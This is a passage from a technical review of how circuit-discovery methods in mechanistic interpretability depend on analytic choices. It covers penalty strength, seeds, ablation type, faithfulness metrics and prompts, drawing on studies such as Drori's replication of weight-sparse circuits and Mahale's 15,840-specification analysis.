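The lack of gate noise can't fully explain the perfect overlap, since Zhang's gates have no noise either. Mondorf and colleagues start every gate from the same score. For prepend that score is 0, so all the gates begin half open. Their seeds therefore seem to vary mainly the order of the data, and much of that variation should average out over 500 passes through the training set. Their gates also change gradually, so rounding errors are less likely to switch a component on or off.

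An overlap of 1.0 is useful. Other researchers can reproduce the circuit, and the seed can't be the reason for a difference between two tasks. But it doesn't show that the model has only one circuit for the task. Take the earlier example of two interchangeable components with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2. Both gates fall at the same rate until they add up to 0.9. The result, with a cutoff of 0.5, depends on where they start:

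| Starting gates | Trained gates | Final circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.45 | Empty |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.70 and 0.20 | First component only |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.20 and 0.70 | Second component only |

Each row is reproducible, so repeated runs from the same starting point would have an overlap of 1.0. A noisy method would sometimes return the first component and sometimes the second, and that disagreement would reveal a redundancy that we can't see in these runs without noise.

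The study also contains evidence that a reproducible circuit need not be the only one. Mondorf and colleagues trained some masks that replace removed neurons with their average and others that replace them with zero. Each kind converged to the same mask across seeds, but the two masks for a single task could differ considerably, even when the zero-ablation circuit was highly faithful. Changing the ablation also changes what the circuit has to do, so these aren't quite two solutions to the same problem. A more direct test would keep the ablation fixed and start the gates from many different values.

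Continuous sparsification recovered the correct neurons in four models compiled from short programs, and Edge Pruning recovered the correct edges in two. These tests show that both methods can find a known circuit, but they don't show how much noise and random seeds change the result when a model contains several circuits that work equally well.

### The overlap between seeds as a yardstick

Researchers comparing circuits for two tasks or prompts need to know how much circuits for the same task or prompt overlap. For the string-editing model, most pairs of tasks overlap by 0.20 to 0.30, far below the 1.0 between seeds on the same task. But some of these pairs also differ in λ, because Mondorf and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ for tasks with one string and 10⁻⁵ for tasks with two. For "repeat", which outputs a string twice, the circuit keeps 20% of the neurons at 10⁻⁴ and 32% at 10⁻⁵. Even if the larger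 circuit contained the whole smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.61. The baseline for comparing a one-string task with a two-string task should therefore include the change in λ.

In the CodeLlama-13B experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues report only one circuit for each prompt, with 1,041 edges for the plain instruction and 1,464 for the worked examples (few-shot). The two circuits share 653 edges, an overlap of 0.35. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains much of the model's performance in both settings. Chance can't explain that much sharing, but judging how similar the circuits are requires knowing the overlap between two runs with the same prompt, which the experiment doesn't provide.

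Suppose a researcher repeated both conditions many times and recorded how often each edge appeared. The similarity of the two lists of frequencies, measured by their cosine, would be

S / √(S₁ × S₂)

S is the average number of edges that runs with different prompts share. S₁ is the same average for two instruction runs, and S₂ is the average for two few-shot runs. The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if no edge appears in both. The table shows results for several possible yardsticks, with S set to 653 and on the assumption that runs with the same prompt give circuits of equal size.

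| Overlap between seeds | Edges two instruction runs share | Edges two few-shot runs share | Similarity between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 540 | 759 | About 1 |
| 0.5 | 694 | 976 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 781 | 1,098 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 857 | 1,206 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 1,041 | 1,464 | 0.53 |

If circuits from different seeds overlap by only 0.35, changing the prompt changes the circuit no more than repeating the run does. The unshared edges are then no evidence of a difference between the prompts, and the overlap is the strongest evidence of a common mechanism that overlap can provide. If circuits from different seeds overlap by 1.0, the same 653 shared edges would suggest a substantial difference between the prompts. At the 0.5 to 0.7 found in GPT-2 small, the two prompts would rely on largely similar but not identical sets of edges. That range may not apply to CodeLlama-13B, where training used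 one example per step instead of 32 and removed over 99.9% of the edges.

An overlap between seeds well below 0.35 would be a warning sign, because runs with different prompts shouldn't consistently agree more than runs with the same prompt. One possible cause is using the same seed for both prompts, since identical noise and starting values could favour the same edges in each run.

The compute required is an obvious obstacle to repeating this experiment. Each CodeLlama-13B run took 32 GPUs about 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours, and Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 5,000. One extra run per prompt would have added 2,240 GPU-hours.

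They also tested the circuits' performance, which can give evidence of a shared mechanism without counting edges. The few-shot circuit was 75.75% accurate with the instruction prompt, compared with 79.25% for the instruction circuit. The 653 shared edges alone reached 72.5% with the instruction prompt and 68.25% with the few-shot prompt, where the full few-shot circuit reached 87.25%. Bhaskar and colleagues take gaps like this last one as a sign that additional components are needed. But the edges shared by two few-shot runs might perform just as badly. If one run kept only the first of two interchangeable components and the other kept only the second, their shared edges would include neither. Testing the intersection of two few-shot circuits would show how much of the 19-point gap comes from the change of prompt.

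## Have different runs on one model led to opposite explanations?

The best-documented case of runs on one model leading to conflicting explanations, and not just to different components, is in Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). Drori trained masks on one small language model 100 times, changing only the seed. Many of the circuits chose pronouns by a rule that the full model can't have been using, while circuits from other seeds behaved quite differently. The experiment was a replication of an earlier study that had reported unusually small and readable circuits.

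### Small circuits from sparse models

That study was *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron connects to only a few others, which should make its role easier to understand. They also wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

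For each task they trained a mask over nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a single channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give each node a random starting score. Tuning begins from scores with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so practically every node is on at first.
2. Run the model with only the nodes whose scores are above zero, and hold every other node at its average over the training text.
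3. Compute the error on the task and add a penalty for each node kept, initially 0.0001.
4. Update the scores, using the slope of a sigmoid in place of the step function's slope, and keep them between −1 and 1.
5. After training, search for the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, and rescale and shift the circuit's output scores to fit the task.

A loss of 0.15 means the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. Gao and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each pair of model and task, using 256 pruning runs per pair. They also tried hard concrete gates for pruning, but couldn't improve on this method.

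At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers also used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a failure in the full model. This circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. A long list should therefore dilute the signal, because two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2 but two among 100 average only 0.02. The full model did fail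 in this way, closing long nested lists with one bracket instead of two.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which removed nodes take any of their usual values instead of their average. But they argue that using the average (mean ablation) is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because an unnatural combination of values should harm performance much more often than it helps.

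### Two rules that fit every training prompt

Drori used two-layer models trained on simple stories and set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. The main result mostly held. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks, and on the third task, two of the three sparse models did.

One task was a simplified version of IOI, in which the model has to continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun that matches the first name. The two names had opposite genders in all the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit can get every prompt right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

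| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name | In the pruning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | Yes |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | Yes |
| Leo | Samuel | him | her | No |
| Mia | Rita | her | him | No |

In 77 of the 100 runs, the loss fell below the cutoff of 0.15. Drori tested those 77 circuits on prompts with two names of the same gender. The results have a large spike at zero, meaning that many circuits (Drori doesn't give a count) gave the right pronoun almost no probability, as a circuit following the second-name rule would. The full model was right 81% of the time on these prompts and 89% of the time when the genders differed, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

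The size penalty favors the smaller circuit, whether or not it follows the model's own rule. If both rules fit the pruning data perfectly, each circuit's loss is λ times its number of nodes. Suppose the model uses the first-name rule, which needs 12 nodes, and the second-name rule needs 10. The wrong rule's loss is then lower by 2λ, whatever positive value λ takes. If the two circuits are the same size, the starting scores and the order of the data determine which one training finds. There is no obvious reason for the model's own rule to need fewer nodes, since both rules involve detecting the gender of one name and carrying it to the end of the sentence.

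Training the circuit to match the full model's output instead of the right answer wouldn't necessarily help, because both rules also reproduce the full model's usual answers when the genders differ.

Adding a few prompts with two names of the same gender would change the comparison. Suppose that on these prompts the right circuit gives the correct pronoun a probability of 95% and the wrong circuit gives it 5%, for losses of 0.05 and 3.0. At a penalty of 0.0001 per node, using two fewer nodes lowers the wrong circuit's total loss by only 0.0002. The right circuit therefore has the lower total loss if more than about one prompt in 15,000 is of this kind. Training might still fail to find the right circuit, and the researcher has to think of the competing rule before adding prompts that rule it out.

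The second-name rule may not be a pure invention of the mask. Suppose each name adds a fixed amount to the model's preference for one pronoun over the other. The two amounts add up when the genders differ and oppose each other when they match. Probabilities of 89% and 81% correspond to differences of 2.09 and 1.45 in the model's raw scores, so the first name would contribute 1.77 and the second 0.32. On this rough calculation, some runs discarded the main signal and kept a weak one. (The model may also find same-gender prompts harder for some other reason.)

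Removing the circuit from the full model, as Gao and colleagues did, could expose such a mistake. If the second name contributes just 0.32 and its nodes do nothing else, removing them would only lower the model's probability on opposite-gender prompts from 89% to about 85%.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori also made up a task that the model had no reason to have learned. The prompts were the same kind of sentence with a single name, but the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, so "when rita went to the woods," had to continue with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes reached a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to more than 95% accuracy. The normal pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

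Drori finds the difference in size "somewhat reassuring", and it does give the smaller number some meaning. A 10-node circuit is smaller than any the search could find for a nonsense task, whereas a 30-node circuit for a real task of similar difficulty would be weak evidence that the model contains a mechanism for it. Zhang instead shuffled each trained mask within each part of the network, keeping the number of nodes the same. This control tests whether the particular nodes matter, but it can't show how much a search can achieve by itself, because shuffling a mask involves no search.

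A model with 10,000 nodes has about 4 × 10⁸⁷ possible circuits of 30 nodes. Drori cites earlier work in which masking networks with random weights produced good performance on image tasks, so all the learning came from choosing what to keep.

This can happen because twenty random weights between −1 and 1 have 2²⁰ subsets, about a million. Near the middle of their range, the subset sums are only a few millionths apart, so one of them will be extremely close to almost any moderate value a researcher might want.

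A commenter on Drori's post asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small subnetworks that train well by themselves. Drori replied that the hypothesis concerns subnetworks whose weights are then trained. In the experiments on image tasks, the weights stay random, which makes the result more surprising.

The nonsense circuit probably used structure that random weights would lack. The full model already detects the gender of a name, so the mask only needed to connect that signal to two unrelated words. The result also depends on training the circuit to give correct answers. A circuit trained to match the full model's output would not have learned the nonsense task, because the full model doesn't perform it.

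### The same nodes in a different role

A node's output depends on its inputs, so removing other nodes can change what it does. Drori compared the same nodes before and after pruning and found several changes of role:

- **Attention.** In one pronoun circuit, the only attention nodes are in a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the nodes that compute where the head should attend, so the head attends equally to every token. It still works because the remaining nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to anything else.
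- **First name.** In an IOI circuit, one node's output depends on the gender of the first name and lowers the score of "him". In the full model, the same node's output at the last token doesn't depend on the first name.
- **Questions.** In a circuit for choosing between a question mark and a full stop, one node distinguishes questions from statements. In the full model, it doesn't.
- **Name gender.** Another IOI node is negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model.

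The last change may be the mildest. The node's output is higher for male names than for female names in both versions, so pruning may only have removed a signal that raised the output for every name. The first-name node is a more serious problem, because a circuit can implement the right rule even when part of that rule is computed by a node that does something else in the full model.

Using average values instead of zeros wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attention problem. An attention head compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key. If every key is zero or fixed at the average, all the comparisons give the same result.

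New prompts may not reveal this kind of error either. Same-gender prompts expose the second-name rule because its answers differ from those of the first-name rule, but a circuit that reached the same answers through different steps would pass the same test. Georg Lange describes a related problem with cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLP blocks with more readable features. These transcoders can reproduce the output perfectly while merging two of the model's steps into one, and Lange argues that their sparsity penalty makes them more likely to miss features in the middle layers.

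### How normalisation makes up for missing nodes

Drori suspected that layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, helps small circuits succeed. Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the residual stream vector has a length of 50. After normalisation, the signal is 10/50 = 0.2. A circuit with only two of those nodes adds 1, but if pruning has also shrunk the vector to a length of 5, the signal is again 0.2, the same as with all 20 nodes.

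Drori found that the residual stream just before the last normalisation was indeed smaller in the pruned models. To remove the effect, Drori recorded the scaling factors from the full model and used them in the circuit. In the example, the two-node signal would then be 1/50 = 0.02. Circuits trained with these frozen factors needed many more nodes to reach the same loss.

Larger circuits didn't always describe the model more accurately. With frozen factors, circuits from the larger of two sparse models did better on same-gender IOI prompts, but circuits from the smaller one did worse. Drori still considers freezing the right choice in principle. However, freezing doesn't remove every source of amplification. The last step of Gao and colleagues' pruning method rescales the circuit's output scores, which can also strengthen a weak signal. They say it's unclear whether this rescaling is principled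 in general.

### How far the results reach

The conflicting results on normalisation may come from the choice of hyperparameters. Drori searched for good hyperparameters once for each model and task, then used the same ones for all 100 seeds. The search may have found good hyperparameters for one model and poor ones for the other. The spike at zero therefore shows that this method can return the wrong rule often, but not how often it would do so with other settings. If the search favoured settings that gave small circuits, it may also have favoured whichever rule needed fewer nodes.

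Drori chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and also regrets that choice. Mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter who had run similar experiments reported that zero ablation generally gave larger circuits, and the discussion didn't settle why the results differed.

A better measure of faithfulness proved hard to find. Drori ranked the nodes by how much removing each one damaged the full model, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no interpretable role, and Drori suspects that they only keep the model's activations in their normal range. If so, a circuit could leave them out without misdescribing the algorithm.

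Drori criticizes only the pruning method and says the experiments provide little evidence about sparse training itself. Other evidence suggests that sparse training makes models more readable. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated method that writes a short account of when a weight matters and checks that account on new data. The method uses the whole training distribution instead of a circuit for one task. It could explain 17% to 35% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones.

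The evidence for the list-closing circuit is also stronger than Drori's results might suggest, because the circuit predicted a mistake that the full model then made on prompts outside the pruning data. The second-name circuits failed a similar test.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Another commenter, who had seen similar problems when pruning, blamed the practice of removing everything outside the circuit at once. If one part of the model adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a size penalty favours leaving both out of the circuit. But removing either one alone would change the score by 3, so both are active in the model's computation.

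The commenter proposed testing the circuit with many combinations of the parts outside it switched on or off. A second optimiser, called the adversary, looks for the combination that raises the loss most, and the circuit has to work even then. A circuit that leaves out both parts in the example would no longer pass, because the adversary could switch just one of them back on. A milder version sets the parts outside the circuit at random.

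Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested both versions. They split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use, and trained masks to find the pieces needed for a single prediction, "her" after "The princess lost". The table shows the probability of "her" under three treatments of the pieces outside the circuit. In the full model, the probability is 0.586.

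| Pruning method | Pieces kept | Others removed | Others set at random | Others set by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything else | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Under 0.0005 |
| Random settings | 14 | Not reported | Not reported | Under 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial settings | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit gives the right answer a higher probability than the full model does. This counts against the argument that unnatural combinations of values should mostly harm performance. The argument may hold for combinations chosen at random, but mask training searches for combinations that help. The comparison isn't exact, because Gao and colleagues were defending the use of average values, whereas here the other pieces are removed completely.

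Part of the difference between 6 and 150 pieces could come from the size penalty rather than the adversary. The weight on size (λ) was 1.0 for the small circuit and 0.09 for the large one, while the total weight on prediction errors was the same. The small circuit's collapse under the adversary doesn't depend on comparing the two sizes.

Unlike the second-name rule, the six-piece circuit was incomplete rather than wrong, because it lacks the pieces that suppress other predictions. The pieces it has match the strongest parts of the large circuit almost exactly. Some carry the information that "princess" is female, and others detect a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. The small circuit still predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

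In a second example, different tests led to opposite conclusions about whether a part of the model matters. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes the angle bracket in "<u,v>", and found a circuit of 158 pieces. With everything outside the circuit switched off, they removed the circuit's layer 1 attention outputs, and the probability of the right answer stayed close to 1. By that test, layer 1 attention is dispensable. But removing the same pieces from the full model cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. The adversarial test gave a similar result, 0.021.

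In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team says its findings cast some doubt on subnetworks found by most other methods. This seems a fair warning, but the examples come from one small model, and each mask had to explain only one prediction. A mask that has to work on thousands of varied prompts has less freedom to rely on lucky cancellations, though Drori's results show that it can still have too much freedom when all the prompts share a regularity.

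An adversary might not have exposed the second-name rule, because it changes which parts are on but not which prompts the circuit is tested on. When the two names differ in gender, switching the whole first-name mechanism back on supports the same answer. To expose the rule, the adversary would have to find a part of that mechanism that worsens the circuit's answers by itself, such as a node that favours "him" in every sentence.

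Researchers also have to choose how strong the adversary is. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition of the whole model, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Zeroing every weight matrix in the model gives a divergence of about 67. They don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, and the commenter on Drori's post gave a reason, which is that an adversary with enough freedom can exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. The commenter's team therefore makes the adversary use one combination for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't tailor the noise to each one.

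## How large is the effect of the penalty beside other analytic choices?

No published study seems to have directly compared the penalty's effect with that of other analytic choices for trained masks. A direct test would try combinations of penalty strength, relaxation, gate noise and seed. Arora and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the sparsity setting of their baseline methods in separate sweeps, and the λ sweeps in other studies also changed one setting at a time. These sweeps can't reveal interactions, such as a noise level that matters only when the penalty is strong.

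The broadest sensitivity studies estimate each edge's importance from gradients instead of training masks. They then rank the edges and keep those above a size cutoff. Only some of their findings apply to λ.

### What carries over from a size cutoff

The best-known of these methods is edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's activation between the normal and an altered input by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. A variant, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, which average the slope over several steps between the two inputs.

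The cutoff works much like λ, since both determine how much a component has to contribute to stay in the circuit. Researchers who train masks also have to choose an ablation, a metric and a set of prompts, so evidence about those choices should apply to trained masks too. These studies can't provide evidence about relaxations or gate noise, because their methods have no gates.

Changing a cutoff also alters a circuit less than changing a penalty does. Different cutoffs on one ranking give nested circuits, whereas each new λ needs a new training run that may swap some components for others. Two interchangeable components get equal scores, so a cutoff normally keeps both or neither, while a penalty keeps one. These studies may therefore understate how much λ changes the list of components.

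### The ablation is part of the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested circuit searches on tiny transformers compiled from short programs, so the algorithm is known. One of these models reads a string and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each character. Replacing the edge's value with zero deprives the head of that information and the model fails, so the edge belongs in the circuit. If the replacement is the edge's value on another input, nothing changes because the positions are the same, so the edge doesn't belong.

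Earlier researchers searched for circuits by ablating with values from other inputs but compared the results against the zero-ablation circuit, and their methods seemed to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly, including Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask. They conclude that the best circuit is undefined until researchers specify both the ablation and the metric.

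No choice of λ can settle whether the position edge belongs in the circuit. If removed edges are given values from other inputs, the trained mask should drop the position edge at any λ above zero, because dropping it adds no error, whereas a mask trained with zero ablation should keep the edge until λ exceeds the error it prevents.

Miller and colleagues rescored the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and in one version the median was well over 100%. Replacing ablated activations with values from other inputs instead of averages lowered the score. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a higher score than taking the percentage of the averages. The circuit was the same throughout, so all the variation came from the measurement. In mask training the measurement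 is part of the loss, so changing it can change which components survive.

### Seven configurations on the same data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) runs seven configurations of EAP and its variants on each of several tasks and compares each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The most striking result is an overlap of 0.086, for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task of completing a year. The circuits behind that figure differ in two settings, whose effects can be separated using the published circuit sizes and overlaps.

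| How EAP-IG combines scores | Ablation | Edges | Shared with the median circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Average value | 28 | 28 | 1.00 |
| Sum | Value on altered input | 16 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Median | Value on altered input | 10 | 3 | 0.086 |

Changing only the ablation gave a smaller circuit contained entirely in the median one. Most of the disagreement about which edges matter appeared only when the method of combining scores also changed. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of examples, so faithfulness was no basis for choosing among them.

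The same two changes had no effect on IOI in GPT-2 small, where every combination in the table gave the same 20 edges. But a variant that interpolates between activations instead of inputs returned five edges, only one of which was in the median circuit. The setting that matters most therefore depends on the model and task. The circuits also vary in quality. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they had between 3 and 12 edges and failed to match the full model on at least 69% of examples. Differences between circuits are less worrying when the circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

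Méloux and colleagues also changed several settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small and counted how often each edge appeared, which Bhaskar and colleagues didn't report for their 12 seeds of Edge Pruning. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. The most common edge was in 91.5% of circuits, but only 44 edges were in at least half. The circuits seem to have a small core of common edges and many others that vary from one circuit to another.

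### How much comes from the prompts

Resampling the prompts can change a circuit as much as changing a setting. Méloux and colleagues resampled each task's dataset 100 times with replacement. The resulting circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average across models and tasks, and by 0.67 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Edge Pruning runs with different seeds overlap by a similar amount, 0.5 to 0.7, although the methods and circuit sizes differ.

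Some of this instability comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change by its average slope, even if the slope differs from that average where the change happens. Suppose an edge's value rises by 1 in the first half of the path between the inputs, where the slope is 2, and stays constant in the second half, where the slope is 0. The edge changes the output by 2, but EAP-IG gives it a score of 1. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the slope by the change at each step and gives 2. They ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. Across samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and they were about equally faithful.

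A better score doesn't help when the model handles prompts differently. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, report an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits for paraphrased datasets. The results may be compatible, because a circuit for a whole dataset averages over its templates, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If the model does use different circuits for different templates, the mix of templates in a dataset also influences what λ removes, because a stronger penalty tends to drop components that matter for few prompts.

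Wu and colleagues consider a third kind of variation less serious, namely that faithfulness can be very poor on individual prompts even when it is good on average. Miller and colleagues had found a few prompts on which the IOI circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, which measures its preference for the right answer. Dividing by a full-model preference close to zero can produce such values. If the full model's preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit recovers 2,100% of it, although the two differ by only 0.2. If the preferences are 2.0 and 1.5, the circuit recovers 75%, but they differ by 0.5. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the worst ratios were usually on prompts where the full model had almost no preference, and the absolute differences there tended to be smaller.

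### A partial grid for trained masks

The closest study to a grid over trained masks is *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026). They trained transformers to choose the next step of short logical proofs, and extracted circuits from models with different training and different shares of non-zero weights. Two of their three kinds of circuit came from hard concrete masks. They varied which components a mask could select and whether it treated the query and key inputs of an attention head separately, but kept λ at 0.05.

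The third kind of circuit was the smallest one from a learned ranking that met a limit on the loss. That limit plays a similar role to λ, and changing it reversed one conclusion. At a limit of 0.04, models that had first learned a full curriculum of proofs had larger circuits than models that had first learned only single-rule proofs. At 0.08 and above, they had smaller circuits. The result at 0.04 is weaker because only 30% of the circuits met that limit, compared with 63% at 0.08. When no tested circuit met the limit, the procedure returned the one with the lowest loss.

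Tie-breaking, a much smaller choice, had a larger effect on overlap. Sheng and Fu found an overlap of 0.67 between the ten top-ranked attention heads in a dense model and those in a sparse one. Many heads had equal scores, and their code had broken ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Clipped gates can cause the same problem because many of them can end training at exactly 1, so anyone who reports the "top ten" components of such a mask needs a rule for breaking ties.

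### One analysis in 15,840 versions

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested far more combinations of settings, though without trained masks. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would submit the same account if they used the same tool on the same model but chose different defensible settings.

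The model was GPT-2 small and the task was IOI. Each specification combined choices on seven axes, all taken from published code. Gradient-based methods ranked the edges, and a threshold on the metric determined the circuit's size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on every run, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

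A fixed program summarised each circuit in a short statement that placed the behaviour in the early, middle or late layers and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen specifications gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of specifications, placed the behaviour in the early layers and described the circuit as distributed. The next most common, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers and described the circuit as sparse.

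The table shows how often two specifications still disagreed when they shared one setting, or when their circuits had the same size.

| Held fixed | Options | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 73.2% |
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Scoring method | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of altered inputs | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
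| Seed (which prompts to use) | 5 | 73.1% |
| Circuit size | 10 | 27.5% |

The metric mattered most of the seven axes, but circuit size mattered over three times as much. Size isn't one of the axes because it results from the other choices. It still mattered when the statements didn't mention it. When Mahale reduced the statement to the location alone, 57.3% of pairs disagreed, and holding size fixed lowered this to 27.1%.

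The circuits also got different examples right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on an example 60.3% of the time, but circuits with their accuracy would agree almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. However, the smallest circuits, which had just ten edges and made up a third of the total, were right on only about 51% of examples, so many of these comparisons involve circuits that barely perform the task.

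### How much of the disagreement is real?

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, but size differences alone would produce almost the same figure. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1% with it, and 18% of the pairs compare circuits of those two sizes. If every smaller circuit were contained in every larger one and all circuits of equal size were identical, the median overlap, calculated from the published counts, would be 5%. The mean is more informative, at 14% compared with 29% under perfect nesting. The circuits do disagree about which edges matter, but much less than the 4% suggests.

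The 73.2% also depends on which specifications survived. The threshold rejected 52% of all specifications, including 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. It rejected only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. It also accounts for about 77% of the pairs behind the 59.4% for a fixed metric, so that figure may not hold for an analyst who settles on another metric.

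Mahale weighted every combination of options equally, including some that researchers would rarely use, so the results don't measure how often published papers would disagree. They also come from one model and one task. A replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, has a published plan but no results yet.

The program that writes the statements may also be a weak point. Changing the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed made little difference, with disagreement between 70% and 77%. The location label is harder to defend for large circuits. Mahale notes that a random circuit with at least 1,000 edges touches all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, and that the program can then return only one statement. The program also returned a single statement for all the discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which must have been "early layers, distributed" given the counts.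 If these circuits also touch nearly every component, the program is labelling almost the whole network "early layers".

Leaving out those 2,692 circuits reduces the contradiction between early and late layers but doesn't remove it. Among the 4,869 circuits with up to 2,000 edges, 68% place the behaviour in the late layers, 19% in the early layers and 13% in the middle. Two of these circuits give different locations about 49% of the time, or about 45% if they have the same size. The large benefit of holding size fixed therefore comes mostly from no longer comparing these circuits with the very large ones.

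The discovered circuits are still better than random ones. At equal size, their statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The advantage is clearest for small circuits. At 20 edges, the discovered circuits' statements differed in 34% of pairs, compared with 66% for random circuits.

### What the size result means for λ

The threshold in this grid is the closest counterpart to λ. Under the same threshold, circuit size varied widely depending on the ablation and the altered inputs. Combinations of those two choices explained 79% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size, while the threshold explained 4%. Mahale concludes that standardising the ablation would fix the sizes but not the statements. That conclusion seems premature, because the table holds only one of the two choices constant at a time.

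λ has the same weakness as the threshold. Suppose removing a component raises the mismatch by 0.05 under zero ablation and by 0.005 under mean ablation. At λ = 0.01, the component stays in one circuit and disappears from the other. Two analysts who agree on λ but not on the ablation have therefore standardised very little. To compare ablations, metrics or relaxations, they would do better to adjust λ in each case until the circuits are the same size. Otherwise they can't tell a different choice of components from a longer or shorter list of the same ones.

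However, among circuits with up to 2,000 edges, pairs of the same size still led to different statements 34% to 58% of the time, depending on the size. Two analysts can tune λ to get the same number of components, but may still place the behaviour in different layers if they use different ablations, metrics or prompts.

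## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two analysts who find different circuits for one task may have found two mechanisms in the model, or two descriptions of the same mechanism. Alternatively, one of the circuits may work only in isolation, by a mechanism the full model doesn't use. Researchers disagree about which case is typical. Mahale argues that a circuit can't serve as evidence in an audit if a second analyst with equally defensible settings would report a different one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a search picks one member of a large family of interchangeable circuits, so different results needn't conflict.

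### Thousands of explanations for one small network

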